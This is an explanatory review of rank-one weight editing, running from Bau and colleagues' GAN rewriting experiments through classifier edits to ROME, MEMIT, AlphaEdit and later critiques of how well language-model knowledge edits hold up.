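Bau and colleagues built a three-step interface that hides all of this from the user. Their main example puts hats on horses, using a StyleGAN v2 generator trained on photographs of horses. StyleGAN v2 is a newer design than Progressive GAN.

In the copy step, the user brushes over a riding helmet in one generated image, and the program takes the layer's features there as the new value. In the paste step, the user places the helmet on a horse's head in another image, and the features that enter the layer at that spot become the key for that value. In the context step, the user marks the heads of several other horses to show how widely the change should apply, and these selections determine the direction $d$. The program then updates the weights in about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

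After the edit, horses of various shapes and poses wear hats. The training photographs contained no horses with hats, and the original generator drew none. But the helmet came from the generator, so the edit combines two things the network could already draw. The paper doesn't measure how often the hats appear. Its gallery shows only the 12 images out of 1,000 that best match the marked context, so it is little evidence of how the edit affects horses that match less well.

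### Domes, trees and smiles

The team measured three other edits on 10,000 images each. Two replaced the domes on churches, one with spires and the other with trees, and the third gave faces open-mouthed smiles. The team used a segmentation network to count how many dome pixels had changed to the right category, and a classifier to count smiles. To measure unwanted change, they used LPIPS to compare the images before and after each edit, leaving out the region that was supposed to change. LPIPS is a score based on the internal features of an image classifier, and it is 0 for identical images.

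| Method | Dome to spire | LPIPS | Dome to tree | LPIPS | Smiling faces | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions (projected) | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 | 84.37% | 0.04 |
| One layer, restricted directions ($\Lambda$ optimised directly) | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 | 87.44% | 0.14 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 | 90.94% | 0.30 |
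| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 | 85.78% | 0.40 |
| Copying the edit between matching points in images | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 | 94.81% | 0.32 |
| Unedited generator | – | – | – | – | 78.37% | – |

The spire edit clearly succeeded. Editing one layer instead of all the weights accounts for most of the gain in domes changed, while restricting the direction of the edit accounts for most of the fall in unwanted change. However, the edit used ten directions, so it isn't a rank-one result. A dome pixel also counted as a success if the segmentation network now labeled it as building, so a dome that turned into a plain roof would have counted too.

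The tree edit used a single direction and changed fewer than half of the dome pixels, though still far more than fine-tuning did. Marking several contexts helped, since a direction computed from one image changed only 39.72% of those pixels.

The edit raised the share of smiling faces by only 6 percentage points, which means that, on balance, it made a little over a quarter of the unsmiling faces smile. Every baseline in the table produced more smiles but also changed the rest of the face much more. Raters judged the fine-tuned faces more realistic than the rank-limited ones only 8.7% of the time, and they had no real preference between the rank-limited faces and the unedited ones. With spires, they preferred the unedited churches 63.8% of the time, so that edit did make the images somewhat less realistic.

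The fine-tuning baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. The paper describes it as optimising only the match to the altered examples, with no penalty for changing other images, so unsurprisingly other things changed.

Later work suggests that overfitting comes as much from having too few varied examples as from having too many weights to tune. Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, let users warp the shapes of objects in up to ten images, for example to give cats longer ears. They then multiplied the examples by giving each one many random colours and textures, which is easy in a StyleGAN because its early layers control shape and its later ones control colour and texture. Without the extra examples, tuning all the weights matched the warped cats less closely (an LPIPS of 0.40 in the edited region) than a rank-50 change to one layer (0.35). With them,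 tuning all the weights was slightly better, at 0.28 against 0.30, and preserved the rest of the image about equally well. The 2020 method takes seconds, whereas training with the extra examples took at least 20 minutes, even when only one layer changed.

### Removing watermarks

Bau and colleagues compared this method with switching off units. The church generator sometimes draws text across the middle or along the bottom of an image, resembling the watermarks on stock photographs in its training data. The researchers marked the text in ten generated images and picked the 60 units that were most active there relative to their usual variation. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

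| Method | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 64 | 26 |
| Zeroing 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Zeroing 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rank-one update left them largely unchanged. The paper shows this in example images but doesn't measure it.

The result favours editing directions over editing units. The text apparently involves many units, and the generator also uses some of them for other purposes, so zeroing more units removes more text but does more harm. A direction can include each unit to a different degree and so avoid some of this trade-off. Still, the comparison is not entirely fair. The team chose the units by their activity, without the search for causal effects used in *GAN Dissection*, and set them to zero, whereas it tuned the rank-one update to its target by gradient descent. The difference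 between four leftover watermarks and none in 1,000 images is also small.

The rank-one update also relied on the units, because it required an example of a church without its watermark. The team made one by zeroing the 30 units in an image where this worked well. Although the update imitated that ablation and was limited to a single direction, it removed text that the ablation had missed. A plausible reason is that the restriction kept the part of the change that was specific to text and discarded the side effects.

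### Reversing reflections

In the kitchen generator, a Progressive GAN, adding windows to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops far from the windows. To reverse this effect, Bau and colleagues generated two versions of each of 15 kitchens, using the window units to add or remove windows. A user marked where the reflections differed, and the team then optimised one layer to produce dark tabletops when there were windows and bright ones when there were none. After a rank-one change to layer 6, adding windows weakened the reflections. Torralba told MIT News, in *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, that associations of this kind can be "not only located but reversed".

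The evidence consists of example images, without a count of how often the reversal works. In this experiment, the team found the direction by optimisation instead of computing it from $C^{-1}k_*$, reducing the change to its single strongest direction every ten steps. The result shows that changing one layer along one direction can be enough to reverse a relationship between distant objects, but it doesn't test the formula for predicting that direction.

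### Where the method breaks down

Treating a layer as a memory makes sense only if the features at one position represent much the same thing regardless of their surroundings. To check this, Bau and colleagues kept a small patch of features, set everything around it to zero, and compared the resulting image with a crop of the same size from a complete image. The two were most alike for feature maps 6 to 11 in StyleGAN v2 and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN. In earlier layers, neighbouring positions depend on each other too much for this kind of edit. The user has to choose among the suitable layers. The team edited the seventh convolutional layer for churches and the ninth for faces. For the reflections, they tried every layer and kept the one that fitted best.

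An edit that removed glasses from faces used three directions, yet often left behind the side arms and the distortion caused by the lenses. Removing the trees in front of buildings took ten directions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one rule corresponds to one line of memory, unless "glasses" is several rules, which is difficult to tell without an independent way to count rules.

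According to MIT News, the researchers found that some rules seemed impossible to edit. Bau's (2020) workshop slides, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, list putting doors in the sky as a difficult case. Switching on door units had almost never produced a door there. This may be because later layers suppress a misplaced door, in which case rewriting a single earlier layer would not help.

The method also works poorly for changing an object's shape. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their warped cats, it had an LPIPS distance of 0.53 in the edited region, compared with 0.30 for their own method. Raising the rank from 1 to 50 made no difference. They attribute this to the method's training objective, which is designed for copying and pasting.

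## From editing image generators to editing language models and other networks

The update formula needs a matrix, a key and a new value, none of which is specific to images, and nearly every neural network contains matrices. Bau and several groups of co-authors applied the formula to image classifiers in 2021 and to language models in 2022.

### Classifiers and shapes

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau and Torralba, used the same rank-one update on classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). They took the key and value from two versions of one photograph, such as a van on an ordinary road and the same van on a snowy one, instead of copying from one generated picture to another. The layer's input for the snowy road became the key, and its output for the ordinary road became the value. After the edit, the classifier should process any snowy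 road much as it processes an ordinary one.

Editing a VGG-16 classifier with a single pair of this kind, in which snow was pasted over the road in a picture of a police van, lowered its error rate on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning on the same pair did not. The edit could have hurt classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis, but accuracy on 246 test images containing snow fell only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

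The team also edited CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. CLIP labels a teapot "iPod" if someone sticks a note with that word on it. Editing the network to treat the written word as a blank patch corrected all of these errors in the test. Fine-tuning corrected many of them, but it tended to create new errors, such as linking the word "iPod" to whichever object was in the training example.

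In a larger automated test, edits based on three examples from one class often removed over 20% of the errors in other classes, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. This is better evidence than the gallery of horses with hats that an edit can change a general rule, because the errors were counted in classes that played no part in the edit. The method worked even better when the team matched keys and values across the whole image, whereas the 2020 paper had matched them only in the marked region. The team suspects that this helps keep the rest of the image unchanged.

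Wang and colleagues, who warped the shapes of cats, kept less of the original method. They still made a low-rank change to one layer, but they learned both factors of that change by matching finished images instead of computing a direction from stored keys. They also found that users could combine edits by adding the weight changes, for example to get cats with ears that are both long and curly.

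### Facts as keys and values

Meng and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the observation that solving a constrained least-squares problem inserts a new key and value optimally. They call their own method for editing language models Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

A GPT model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using two matrices. ROME treats the second matrix as the memory.

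Suppose someone wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The key is the input to that matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. Gradient descent finds the value by searching for an output vector that makes the model continue the sentence with "Paris", since there is no existing example to copy as there was with the riding helmet. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The matrix $C$ comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. Because ROME edits a plain matrix multiplication, it can calculate $\Lambda$ directly from the formula in the previous section.

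The team chose which layer to edit using a method they call causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run, and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject raised it by 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts contributed much more at that token than the attention parts, which is why ROME edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer.

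### ROME against fine-tuning and knowledge neurons

The team tested ROME on false facts, because a model might already half-know a true one. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and repeated the test with paraphrased prompts. They also checked that similar subjects kept their true answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for 7,500 facts, edited one at a time in GPT-2 XL:

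| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the new fact but also altered many neighbouring ones, while the limited version mostly failed when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME largely avoided both problems. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, an error it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts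 than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

The knowledge-neurons method uses gradients to find individual neurons that matter for a fact, then adds a multiple of the new answer's word vector to their weights. Its poor score is only weak evidence for editing directions rather than units. The method barely changed GPT-2 XL, but Dai and colleagues had demonstrated it on BERT, a different type of language model. ROME also tunes its value until the model produces the desired answer, while the neuron method adds an untuned vector. A fair test would tune both and restrict one of them to a few neurons.

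ROME's edits also work in only one direction, because a key leads to a value but not the reverse. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model needs another edit to name the Space Needle when someone asks for a landmark in Paris.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, again including Bau, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. It gives up the requirement that each new key return exactly its new value, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the gaps between the desired and current outputs, the change to the matrix is

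$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the matrix $C$ from before, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old memories count. With only one new fact, this change has the same direction as ROME's but stops short of the target. In the worked example from the previous section, where the second output had to rise from 1 to 6, it would rise only to about 3.8.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had identified. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases, and the overall score was 85.8. After 10,000 successive edits, ROME scored about 50% on all three tests, the same as choosing between the two answers at random. Its performance had begun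 to fall at 32 edits.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends MEMIT to models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. It reports no observable loss on six general benchmarks after editing.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they ran causal tracing at a range of layers, edited the same layers with ROME, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found more information about the fact.

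The tracing results did little to predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to just 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. But they found the same pattern with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with other editing methods, and when the task was to erase a fact or strengthen it. Tracing explained only about another 3% of the variation in the most favourable case, which they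 designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. Tracing may still have helped find the right token, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject's name.

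The result also matters for the image work. Hase and colleagues list both of the 2020 papers by Bau and colleagues among the studies that intervene on part of a network to support a claim that a behaviour is located there. A successful edit shows that a layer can control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour came from that layer or that editing another layer would have worked less well.

### How well the edits work in use

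In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the near-perfect scores in this field come largely from lenient tests. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct the ones that a model had answered wrongly. On average, the edited Llama-2-7b-chat then answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. Results varied widely between methods. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, but a method that stores its edits outside the original weights reached only 1.2%.

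The usual tests feed the model the correct answer word by word and check whether it predicts each next word. An early mistake therefore can't lead to others, and the test stops when the correct answer ends. In normal use, an edited model often gives the right answer and then repeats it or adds something false. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8b, letting the model decide when to stop cut ROME's score from 78.3% to 55.6%. So part of the gap arises because the model fails to stop, not because it fails to learn the fact.

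Repeated editing was far more damaging. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models in the study, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. Almost all answers to unrelated questions were also wrong. A simple form of fine-tuning did better on the edited questions, averaging 40.5%, but it also ruined most unrelated answers. MEMIT worked best when it received all the edits in one batch, as its designers intended, but its success rate still stayed below 30%. That result is hard to compare with MEMIT's 98.9% on GPT-J, because the GPT-J test only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

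Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit, published in 2025, to prevent this damage. The original formula only shifts a change away from common keys, while AlphaEdit confines it to the null space of the stored keys, the directions in which those keys have practically no component. The old outputs should therefore stay the same.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with older methods and with SCR, which leaves the weights alone, looks up relevant facts in a separate store and adds them to the prompt. These are their results after a sequence of edits to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1:

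| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR (no weight changes) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit solves part of the problem. With it, the model still worked after a sequence of edits that broke it under ROME, and after 100 edits its mathematical reasoning was nearly as good as before. But AlphaEdit also halved the model's score on unrelated questions, and SCR, which looks facts up, did much better on every measure. SCR makes each answer slower because the model has to process a longer prompt, while editing the weights doesn't slow answers down.

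Ren and colleagues also offer an explanation for the damage. A layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the shift relative to their normal size there is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the activations in that direction. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, $\sigma_k$ is over 100 million times larger for the strongest direction than for the weakest. A shift that is negligible in one can therefore swamp the normal signal in the other, and repeated edits add up. As edits accumulated, larger relative shifts went with worse recall of the edited facts for ROME and MEMIT, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. For AlphaEdit, there was no significant relationship. The theory may therefore explain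 why the older methods collapse, but it does not account for AlphaEdit's remaining weaknesses, and Ren and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis.

Other recent work suggests that standard tests miss some of the harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tested edited models on slightly altered internal representations of words instead of a fixed list of questions and found changes in knowledge that the usual measures did not detect. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that models with near-perfect editing scores are still prone to producing the original fact.

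### Carrying an edit through to its consequences

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Edited models have generally failed such tests, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason. The key in ROME and MEMIT represents the subject alone, so a question about a different property of the same subject can also retrieve the new value. Across three models, MEMIT made the inserted answer more probable than the correct one for 70% to 75% of such questions, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. For ROME, the range was 51% to 67%. The neighbouring-subjects test in the ROME paper could not detect this, because it changes the subject and keeps the property.

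Part of the problem is that most of these methods use the same high learning rate as ROME for the step that searches for the value. The high rate produces vectors unlike any the model normally generates. Lowering it reduced the errors more than a method designed to prevent them.

Ye and colleagues also found that edits affect more of a model's answers than the usual tests suggest. In those tests, the model must complete a sentence with the final answer straight away. When the team instead put the questions to chat models as a user would, Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. Most answers were either completely right or completely wrong. In about four-fifths of the correct ones, the model first stated the edited fact and then drew the conclusion. Scores for MEMIT rose with the model's general ability, from 47 for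 the weakest of four models to about 60 for the strongest.

This suggests that better models will draw more consequences from the same edit, but the evidence conflicts. The reasoning model that Ren and colleagues tested often abandoned the edited fact while reasoning, either returning to the old fact or inventing an explanation to keep its argument coherent. Even after a single edit to that model, ROME scored only 18 out of 100 on the edit's consequences, compared with 42 for looking the fact up.
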